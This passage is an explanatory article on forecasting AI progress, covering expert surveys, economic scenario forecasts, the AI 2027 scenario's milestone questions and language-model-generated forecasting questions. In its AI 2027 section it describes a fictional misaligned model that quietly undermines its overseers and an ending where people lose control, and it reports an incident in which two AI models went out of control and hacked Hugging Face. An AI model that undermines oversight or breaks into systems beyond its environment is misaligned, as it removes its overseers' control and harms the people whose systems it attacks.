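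The word "slow" might also have influenced the answers. If a survey presents a great deal of progress as the minimum, respondents may conclude that they should expect more. Bouchard pointed out that the institute itself had found this kind of effect before. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered as one in some number and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

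Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, answered that the extinction result mostly reflected the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. He described the scenarios as a trade-off between brevity and completeness, since covering every combination of abilities would take many more scenarios and tired respondents give worse answers. The institute had tested a version with a section on what AI could already do, but that also made the survey longer. Because the question asks for the best match, a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. Other LEAP questions allow for much lower forecasts.

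He also said that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Another commenter, Toby Crisford, found that hard to believe and suggested having a lowest scenario in which AI hardly improves and asking separately about its present abilities.

Crisford's suggestion seems better than the original. "Best match" makes the slow scenario a valid answer for someone who expects stagnation, but it groups that person with someone who expects AI to do half of all day-long programming jobs. Those are different routes, and a vote for "slow" in 2030 won't distinguish between them. A fourth scenario would have added perhaps a paragraph to a question that already filled three and a half pages.

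### The panel in 2026

In its June 2026 update, the Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer form of panel resolution. It asked for the chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that general AI exists. That is a single event, so a forecast of 80% is clearly a probability rather than a share of the vote.

The definition was also narrower than the scenarios and did not involve robots. It required a commercial system to do better than nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming such a system arrives this century, the median expert forecast gave a 25% chance of it by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

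The panel's average rating of AI's importance by 2040 had risen since 2025, but about three quarters of the panelists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast on Silver's scale. Another 11% lowered their forecast by more than one level.

The institute also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, which avoids one weakness of the original question. If AI reaches that level in 2032, a vote in December 2030 will show only that it hasn't yet. Asking for a date can show whether a forecaster expects the scenario soon after 2030 or never.

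### How the scenarios compare with AI at the end of 2026

AI has already exceeded some parts of the slow scenario, with four years left in the forecast period. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. But in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved using AI. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems published in 2000. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2040.

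In software, the leading systems often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This exceeds the slow scenario, in which systems can finish half of all eight-hour jobs, but it isn't clear that it matches the moderate scenario, in which they can finish "almost all" jobs of up to five days. For the moderate scenario, reliability is a harder requirement than job length, because a system that finishes a week's work only half the time would not meet it.

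The pace of research still looks some way short of the rapid scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. At double speed, a four-year project would take two years, whereas in the rapid scenario it would take months at most. But the estimate surprised even these forecasters, who were already among those expecting the fastest progress. All of them now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

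Robots may be the hardest part of the slow scenario to achieve. In December 2025, Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, and that an optimistic analyst at Morgan Stanley expected general-purpose ones around 2035. Those forecasts are for more capable robots than the slow scenario's, which can load a dishwasher but needs a consistent environment and occasional help. The forecast robots are much closer to the moderate scenario's, which can work in any American home.

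A panelist voting in 2030 may therefore have to choose between scenarios that are each partly right. If AI is doing research at the rapid level while robots are still at the slow one, some panelists may vote for "moderate" as a compromise, even though that scenario would describe neither correctly. The result would hide the most important fact about the route, that AI had advanced much further in thinking than in physical work.

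These developments weaken the claim that the slow scenario was absurdly ambitious, at least for work done on a computer. They also fit Todd's finding that nearly everyone had been too cautious. They don't resolve the objection about wording, because a misleading question can still push people towards the right answer.

### Growth with and without rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of vote shares by asking respondents for their own probability of each scenario. They also forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn. The final sample had 121 experts, of whom about 70 were economists, 27 worked at AI companies and 24 researched AI policy. The survey also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

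On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They therefore gave at least moderate progress a 61.4% chance, yet their forecasts for the economy were close to normal. Their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5%, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The other groups' median forecasts were also 2.5%.

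The economists' median forecast under rapid progress was annual growth of 3.5% by 2050. Twenty years at that rate would make the economy 99% larger, compared with 64% at 2.5%. Under the same scenario, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. The experts attributed roughly half of that fall to AI, which amounts to about 10 million lost jobs. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

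These are big changes, but the United States has seen similar ones before. It grew about that fast after the Second World War, and participation was that low before women entered the workforce in large numbers. Economists said they were cautious because of slow adoption, shortages of infrastructure, an ageing population and the decades that earlier technologies took to change the economy.

The growth figures also imply that, for the median economist, even AI that could match the best human researchers would not be a very informative indicator of growth. If one economist held all these views, her forecast for growth without rapid progress would have to be about 2.3%, since 0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × 2.3% is about 2.5%. News that raised her chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would then lift her overall growth forecast from about 2.5% to only 2.9%.

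It would be much more informative about danger. In mid-2026, LEAP used the slow and rapid scenarios as conditions for questions about risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts.

| | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
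| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all risk of a catastrophe that size this century | 30% | 67% |
| Reported US losses from cybercrime, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Worried and unworried forecasters agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale. The fivefold difference comes from conditional forecasts, so it does not show what deliberately slowing AI would achieve.

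### Do experts disagree about pace or about effects?

Two economists may both forecast 2.5% growth for different reasons. One may doubt that AI will become very capable, while the other expects very capable AI but thinks it will take decades to change the economy. By asking about growth in each scenario, researchers can measure how much of the disagreement among economists is about AI's capabilities and how much is about its economic effects.

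LEAP had done a simpler calculation for its own questions. It found that panelists' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the total variation, and differences between panelists accounted for the other 51%. Karger and colleagues add the scenarios to this calculation, using the law of total variance. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(Y | S)]

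The first term measures how much average growth differs between scenarios. The second measures how much growth still varies within a scenario, and it splits further into disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty.

Their appendix illustrates the method with two forecasters, A and B, and combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one. C and D in the next table are an invented second pair whose averages are close to the economists' real ones. All four are equally uncertain about their own growth forecasts, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points if it isn't.

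| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| C | 14% | 5% | 3% | 3.3% |
| D | 14% | 2% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

A and B disagree by about 1.6 points overall, mainly because A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely. If B adopted A's probability and kept her own growth forecasts, her overall forecast would rise to 3.8% and most of the gap would close. C and D also disagree by about 1.6 points, but they agree about the pace of AI and differ because C expects more growth in either case.

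For A and B together, the chance of rapid progress is 25%. Their average growth forecast is 7.6% if it happens and 2.24% if it doesn't, with each forecast weighted by the probability its author gave to that case. The variance between the scenarios is therefore

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39

The total variance is 6.05, so the scenarios account for 89% of it. For C and D, the averages are 3.5% and 2.3%, so the variance between scenarios is only 0.17 out of a total of 1.33.

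| Share of total variance | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Between scenarios | 89% | 13% |
| Disagreement about growth within scenarios | 3% | 55% |
| Forecasters' own uncertainty within scenarios | 8% | 32% |

The top row includes shared uncertainty about pace as well as disagreement about it. Even if everyone gave rapid progress the same 25% chance, their uncertainty would count as variance between scenarios. Of A and B's 89%, only about 11 points come from the difference between their probabilities. A high figure in that row therefore doesn't prove that people disagree about pace, though a low one means they can't disagree about it much.

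As with C and D, the disagreement among experts in the actual survey about the long-run economy came more from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different views of how soon it would arrive. The experts also differed much more within each profession than between professions, so employees of AI companies and academic economists do not form two opposing camps.

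### Cunningham's contrary view

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast its abilities will improve. Published estimates seem to fit his view. Karger and colleagues divide them into three schools according to how much human labour their authors think AI can replace. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, assuming what he considers realistic near-term adoption. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, at the high end, give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can substitute broadly for human workers. Both estimates could be right, because they concern AI systems with very different abilities.

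The survey tests this by asking respondents to assume the same scenario. If Cunningham were right, this should bring their forecasts closer together. Instead, the economists' forecasts were fairly close together overall and spread out when they assumed rapid progress. They had agreed overall partly because they didn't expect rapid progress.

But the scenarios fix AI's abilities only until 2030, and the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who accept that AI matches the best human researchers in 2030 can still disagree about whether progress then levels off or leads to machines far beyond any human. The calculation counts this disagreement about pace as one about economic effects. The same disagreement could also explain why forecasts spread out under the rapid scenario, where the range of possible later abilities is widest.

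Combining the slow and moderate scenarios creates a similar problem. It hides any disagreement about which of the two is more likely, and the economists gave them a total probability of 86%. If one person were certain of slow progress and another of moderate progress, the calculation would treat them as agreeing completely about pace and count any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about effects.

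Both problems make disagreement about pace look smaller than it is. The survey still shows that economists would disagree about growth in 2050 even if they agreed on what AI can do in 2030, but it doesn't show that Cunningham is wrong about the years between. A fairer test would be to ask economists about growth in the early 2030s under each scenario, or to describe AI's abilities in 2045 before asking about growth in 2050.

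The answer affects which indicators to choose. If Cunningham is right, economists should gradually come to agree about growth as new results on AI's abilities come in. If the survey is right, they could still disagree even after AI had passed every test, and it would be more useful to ask how quickly firms adopt AI and what happens to the people whose work it does. Uncertainty about those effects may also help explain why the economists preferred limited policies. About 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, while 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public supported both the limited and the more sweeping measures.

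### Eight hours per respondent

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 121, or one in 40, ended up in the final sample. Answering in this much detail took each respondent about eight hours. A typical LEAP survey takes 44 minutes, and experts receive about $167 for it and members of the public $8.

A scenario-based survey also gives people many chances to contradict themselves. For example, a respondent's overall median forecast for growth can't be lower than all three of her scenario medians, however likely each scenario is. The researchers checked for such contradictions and asked people to revise inconsistent answers, but a revision doesn't show which number was wrong. If a respondent's median is 2% growth overall but at least 2.2% in every scenario, she can raise the overall forecast or lower one of the scenario forecasts. Near the end of an eight-hour survey, she may choose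 whichever is quicker to change.

The low response rate is harder to fix. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to make the sample more representative, but weights can only correct for recorded characteristics, such as age or field. Economists willing to spend a working day forecasting the effects of AI may take the technology more seriously than colleagues who ignored the invitation, or may have more time. The forecasts that assume rapid progress are also unlikely to be tested. The economists estimate an 86% chance that rapid progress will not occur, and even if it does, the figures for growth in 2050 will not be available for another two decades.

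## Turning one scenario into dated milestones: the AI 2027 question series

The economists' growth forecasts for 2050 will take decades to check. Readers can check *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) much sooner, because it dates almost every event to a month or season. In its scenario, AI goes from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Metaculus launched a series of questions about the scenario in June 2025, two months after it came out.

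The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and DeepCent, its main Chinese competitor. The events that matter here come in this order:

- Late 2025: OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research.
- Mid-2026: The Chinese government nationalises AI research.
- Early 2027: China steals the weights of a later OpenBrain model, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy of it.
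- March 2027: OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, which can do any programming task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.
- Later in 2027: AI takes over most of the research. Agent-4, a misaligned model, quietly undermines its overseers while preparing its successor. After a leak, the US government starts to oversee the company directly.
- End of 2027: AI reaches superintelligence. In one ending the race continues and people lose control, and in the other the company slows down and they keep it.

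Lifland, one of the story's writers, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose a detailed story, despite it being less likely to come true, because it supplies specific hypotheses. He adds that the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

### From story events to questions

ChristianWilliams (2025) announced the series in *Forecast AI 2027*, with milestones for AI capabilities, the race between the US and China, and government oversight. By July 2026, Metaculus listed 16 questions in the series. Seven questions on the platform closely fit the AI 2027 scenario. Five of these probably belong to the series, because they opened between 11 and 14 June 2025, the week it launched.

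The central AI capability in the story is doing AI research. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) uses a score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, as a proxy for it. Each problem's designers wrote a strong solution in advance, which scores 1, so a score of 1.5 is comfortably better. In mid-2025, the median date from 13 forecasters was 31 March 2027, in the same month that the story's OpenBrain develops its superhuman coder.

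The gap between American and Chinese AI is harder to observe. In the story, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) defines the gap as the American lead, in months, on three benchmark measures on 1 January 2027. Anyone can check that number, but a company's best unreleased model may not appear on any of the benchmarks.

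Public alarm was the easiest part of the scenario to turn into a forecasting question, because the scenario already includes a poll result in which 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) covers the same poll answer in January 2028, but includes technology in general.

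The other questions cover political control and the concentration of computing power. They include two from Metaculus, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025). The June 2026 figures in the table come from the listing beside a question by Anthony.

| Kind | Question | 2025 forecast | 2026 forecast |
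|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Date of a 1.5 score on RE-Bench | 31 March 2027 (mid-2025) | – |
| Capabilities | Largest share of computing capacity held by one organisation, January 2028 | 25.4% (autumn) | – |
| Race | American lead on three benchmark measures, January 2027 | 2.4–3.1 months (October) | 1.9–2.3 months (June) |
| Race | American share of AI computing performance, January 2028 | – | 62.8% (June) |
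| Race | US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | – | 9% (June) |
| Oversight | US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2029 | 20% (autumn) | 23% (June) |
| Oversight | Americans naming AI or technology as the most important problem, January 2028 | 19.3% (August) | 11.7% (July) |

The forecast for public alarm fell the most. One forecaster pointed out that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% for three years. Metaculus's count of forecasters also fell, from 136 to 96, so some of the change may come from people leaving.

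All seven questions were still open at the latest dates in the table. The earliest scheduled resolution is June 2027, for the question on the American lead, so none was due to be scored by December 2026. The questions on RE-Bench, government control and an agreement with China could each resolve sooner if the event it covers happens.

### Events that outsiders can't see

ChristianWilliams's announcement mentions signs of misalignment in its summary of the story, but none of the three kinds of milestone covers them. A question about them would be hard to write because if Agent-4 successfully undermined its overseers, nobody would be able to report it.

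The superhuman coder poses a similar problem. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* dates the milestone to when the leading company develops such a system internally, which could be months before anyone else knows. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026* excludes questions that nobody could resolve accurately, such as whether OpenAI has a secret Agent-1 speeding up its research.

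Even the amount of computing power used to train a model is usually secret. Traders on Manifold could bet on whether a company would release a model trained with 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2025, and in October 2025 they put the chance at 57%. In March 2026, more than two months after the deadline, the price was still 28%. If the event had been measurable, the price would have been close to 0% or 100% by then. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) was a similar question with a deadline of June 2027, but RAND closed the platform before that date.

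Question writers can make the theft of weights resolvable by requiring the lab to announce it, as in Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that*. In May 2026 the market stood at 41%. One trader bet against it because an attacker would have to steal the weights, not just code or documents, and the company would then have to announce a theft it had strong reasons to hide. A "no" could therefore mean that the labs kept their weights secure or that one of them concealed a theft.

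An incident in July 2026 shows how much a question's wording can matter. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models went out of control and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts a huge public collection of AI models. Before the incident, the listing beside a question by Anthony gave a median date of November 2028 for an AI gaining unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment. The hack was much like that event and came more than two years earlier. But in September, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm* (2026) gave only a 7% chance of confirmation that the AI agents had taken any OpenAI weights. That figure combines the chance that a theft happened with the chance that someone will prove it within four months.

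### How the writers graded themselves

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the story's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimated the pace of real progress relative to the story. If the story's company reaches a revenue level in six months and the real one takes a year, the pace is 50%. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports an overall pace of about 65% and finds most of the descriptive predictions on schedule.

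The predictions varied in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

The 65% also depends on how the writers combined the predictions. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do. The median of the individual predictions was 84%. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, it would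 happen between roughly May 2027 and July 2028. The writers preferred the slower figure and expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

METR's estimates of task length were advancing at 104% of the pace in the AI 2027 writers' central model, but at only 66% of the pace on an erroneous graph the writers had published.

The descriptive predictions leave more room for judgement, and the writers graded their own work. One reader objected that they never specified what they meant by companies updating models "frequently". The writers acknowledge a clear miss on the race between American companies. They estimate that the leader was at most two months ahead, while the scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months. Changing the scenario's pace would not correct that error. OpenBrain's lead gives it time to automate research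 in secret, which would be much harder for a company with rivals two months behind.

Their forecasts have since moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published with the story, gave median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for a superhuman coder, with ranges from 2026 or 2027 to at least 2040. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz attributes the 2028 median to Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 to Lifland and 2033 to his own company, FutureSearch. So even these forecasters mostly expected the story's central event to come later than it does in the story.

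By January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates had moved later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied to news coverage of the change by describing it as gradual. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The dates became slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in the group's autumn update all its forecasters expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Events had apparently been moving at two-thirds of the scenario's speed at the start of the year, but by autumn its writers' forecasts were back near its original date.

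### The story and the news in late 2026

The writers had named several numbers to watch during 2026. The most important is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a leading company's software research. In the story, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. This prediction scored badly in the grading, but one of the writers explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting level. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's pace had doubled, so the story no longer looks far ahead of events on uplift, though the two measures differ.

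AI 2027's central model implied that AI would complete three-week tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Three working weeks are 120 hours, so task length would have to double more than five times in under eight months from METR's May estimate of about 3 hours.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026 and has $55 billion in annualised revenue. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. By 4 December, according to Fortune, its shares were about 45% above their offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

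Political events have matched the story less closely. In the scenario, China nationalises AI research in mid-2026, but by March Manifold traders had cut the chance of this from 13% to 9%. A Fudan University commentary describes a White House memo that accuses groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. Distillation could help China catch up, much as the theft of model weights does in the story, but it would not resolve a question about stolen weights.

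In the story, American officials also consider attacking Chinese data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) records that the think tank CNAS suggested such strikes in a report, which many people criticised as reckless. No attack has happened. American and Chinese officials were due to hold talks on AI in the same month as the report, according to the Center for American Progress (2026). The proposal and the planned talks both resemble parts of the story, but they suggest different endings.

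### Five forecasts of 80%

Accurate forecasts for every milestone still wouldn't give the probability of the whole story. Suppose five milestones each have an 80% chance. The chance that all five happen depends on how they are related:

| Relationship between the milestones | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| They all happen or all fail together | 80% |
| They are independent | 33% |
| Exactly one of them always fails | 0% |

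All five can't be more likely than any one of them, so 80% is the maximum. Independence gives 0.8⁵, or 33%. For the minimum, each milestone fails 20% of the time, and five separate failures of 20% are just enough to cover every possible future. In general, for n milestones with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

In the real forecasts, government control of an AI company before 2029 was at 23% and a US–China agreement was at 9%, so the chance of both is between 0% and 9%, and about 2% if they are independent. A crisis might make both more likely, or a government that had taken over a company might lose interest in limits. The separate forecasts don't show which of these the forecasters had in mind.

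### What order questions and conditional links add

Five milestones can also happen in 120 different orders. If the US government takes control of a company before AI automates its research, officials can influence how the research is automated. In the scenario, the government takes control afterwards, when an AI system is already undermining its overseers. Two questions with a deadline of 2029 would resolve "yes" in both cases.

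An order question is about whether A will happen before B. It is most useful when the predicted dates turn out to be wrong. If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of the predicted pace, nearly every date would be wrong but the order would be unchanged. An order question needs a rule for how it resolves if neither event happens. An event inside a laboratory may also become known too late to establish which came first.

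Metaculus has a few questions about the order of events. In mid-2026, the listing beside a question by Anthony gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading would come before general AI. A related type of question is about the time between events and, like an order question, can stay useful when all the dates move. On Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, the median gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 32.3 months in August 2025, about four months longer than in the mid-2026 listing.

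The alternative is to make each milestone conditional on the earlier ones, as in Carlsmith's chain. If the first has an 80% chance and each of the next four has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is 0.8 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 52%. The chain also covers order if each condition requires the milestones to happen in the right order. The table shows how many questions each method would add to the original five.

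| Added questions | Number | What they establish |
|---|---|---|
| Order of each neighbouring pair | 4 | Whether each step comes before the next |
| Order of every pair | 10 | Which events tend to come early or late |
| Each milestone given all earlier ones | 4 | The probability of all five |
| Remaining yes-or-no combinations | 26 | How all five are related |

Four order questions don't determine the probability of the full order. If each pair has an 80% chance of coming in the expected order, the chance that all four do could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, for the same reason as before. Four conditional links give a single probability, but in the 52% example, the last link has only a 58% chance of being scored.

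In a conditional pair of questions on Metaculus, 12 forecasters predicted when AI would be able to develop AI software. Their forecast was April 2027 if the United States did not restrict computing power before 2026, and July 2028 if it did. The government did not, so Metaculus annulled the later forecast. The pair recorded that forecasters linked a restriction to a date 15 months later, which separate questions about the restriction and the date would have missed.

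A condition can also remove disagreement about timing. At a workshop described in *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, participants assumed that a very advanced system would first appear in the United States by 2035. On that assumption, they gave an average chance of 34% that a government-led project would build and acquire it, with subject experts at 40% and forecasters at 28%. Participants also split the total into five arrangements, from a government-led consortium (14%) to legal compulsion of a private company (3%). Under a single question about "control", some of those arrangements might count and others might not.

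### What a met milestone is evidence for

By the likelihood-ratio test, a milestone supports the story only if it would be less likely on other routes, and many of the early milestones would be just as likely on those routes. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* expects Anthropic's prediction to have clearly failed by mid-2027. But it also expected that by early 2027 AI would make research engineering at leading companies about twice as fast, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. AI has since come close to both, which people who expected the fast route and people who rejected it could each count as a correct prediction.

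A system can also pass a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. The writers graded task length as roughly on schedule by one calculation and uplift as well behind, although both are supposed to track AI's usefulness for research. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. A score of 1.5 on RE-Bench would be real progress on well-defined research problems, but it wouldn't show that AI can choose which problems to work on.

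The best-known rival to the story is the view that AI is a normal technology. In an essay of that name from April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. In November 2025, they and several of the story's writers published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of points on which they agreed. Both sides thought that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, AI might still fail at mundane tasks, and AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that a system with fully human-level abilities, if it arrived and spread in the near future, would not be a normal technology.

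The two sides therefore agree on much of what people follow most closely. The classification below follows from their positions, though neither has given probabilities for these events.

| Milestone | AI 2027 | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| AI saturates most of today's benchmarks | Expected soon | Expected soon |
| AI companies' revenue grows quickly | Expected | Compatible |
| AI research speeds up several times over within a few years | Expected | Unlikely |
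| AI does most cognitive work across the economy by 2028 | Expected | Very unlikely |
| People lose control of the most capable systems | Expected in one ending | Avoidable with ordinary safeguards |

Benchmark scores are slightly useful for telling the two apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey respondents who expected powerful AI sooner also forecast higher scores. But the 2025 results supported neither side clearly. Respondents forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual result was 81%, while AI companies earned about twice as much as respondents expected.

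Acceleration makes a better test, and METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures it with a question about whether some two-year period before 2029 will contain more progress than the six years from 2018 to 2024. At that speed, a year of earlier progress would take four months. Progress means growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as the extra computing power that older ones would have needed to get the same improvement. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was a doubling of speed, short of the tripling that would have to last for two years. Resolving the question would require good data from inside the laboratories.

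Sceptics' predictions need the same precision. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) makes several predictions for the end of 2027, including that "nothing particularly scary happens" and that AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving". OpenAI's models breaking into another company might already count as scary, and a doubling of research speed might count as meaningful self-improvement, but a sceptic could reasonably deny both. METR's threshold would give the two sides a number to settle at least the second prediction.

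## Having language models write the intermediate questions

People wrote nearly all the questions described so far, and it was slow work. The conditional trees study, for example, needed a team of eight to turn its interviews into questions. Language models can now draft questions, check them, look up the answers and make forecasts. Researchers tested models on all of these tasks in 2026, mostly with questions that resolve within a few months.

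### Fifteen hundred questions without a question writer

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch that starts from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. An AI agent that can search the web suggests up to seven rough questions about each text, and another agent gives each question exact terms and a source. Other agents then check whether each question is worth asking, is clearly worded and could be resolved later by an agent. In earlier trials without web searches, the models invented sources for the answers and asked about events that had already been postponed.

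The system drafted 14,073 questions in six days in the autumn of 2025, and 1,499 passed the checks. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed. A human forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four mistakes. Three of the 100 should have had no answer, because the named source hadn't published the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions were unusable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that the agents resolved about 5% wrongly.

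Outside experts who read a sample of the questions in advance were stricter, rejecting 8% as ambiguous or flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting. Using language models still saves a lot of time. Carefully resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so resolving all 1,499 that way would have taken about 325 hours.

The agents had the most trouble establishing that something hadn't happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents resolved it wrongly because they relied on news searches, and the news doesn't reliably cover such additions. The answer was in a database they would have had to search directly.

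For 500 of the main questions, an agent in the system also wrote three to five intermediate questions, or subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast each one. Gemini 3 Pro then used that material in its final forecast. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra research and two more days of news that the subquestions brought in. The experiment also doesn't show which subquestions helped.

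### Letting a market judge the question

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, score the intermediate questions themselves. They use Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, and treat each market as an ultimate question. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a market and a random 30-day window while it was open.
2. A language model reads up to ten news articles from before the window and proposes one yes-or-no question that should resolve within it. The model can't search the web, and its instructions forbid repeating the market's question with an earlier deadline.
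3. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches the news for the answer and the time it became known. Another model checks the time.
4. The researchers compare the average market price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after.

The researchers started with 108,101 markets and removed those on sport, cryptocurrency and weather, those with little trading, and those whose outcome was already nearly certain, which left 293. Eight models each wrote one question per market. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the resolving model on both the answer and its timing in 93% of cases.

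If the price moves from p to p′, the proposed question scores

KL = p′ × log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

The conditional trees study used this divergence to calculate value of information (VOI), and its forecasters said what they would believe after either answer. A market shows only the price after the answer that occurred, and nobody knows how likely that answer was. The VOI of a single question therefore can't be calculated from market prices.

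The average over many questions still works, because likely answers turn up often and unlikely ones rarely. Take the earlier example, in which a forecast of 10% rises to 30% after a yes, which has a 20% chance, and falls to 5% after a no. A yes scores 0.222 bits and a no scores 0.024. If 100 markets each face such a question, about 20 of the questions will resolve yes and 80 no, so the average score is

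(20 × 0.222 + 80 × 0.024) / 100 = 0.064 bits

That is exactly the VOI, though no single question scored close to it.

The general proof rewrites the score using entropy, H, the measure of uncertainty from the conditional trees study:

KL = H(p) − H(p′) − (p′ − p) × log₂(p / (1 − p))
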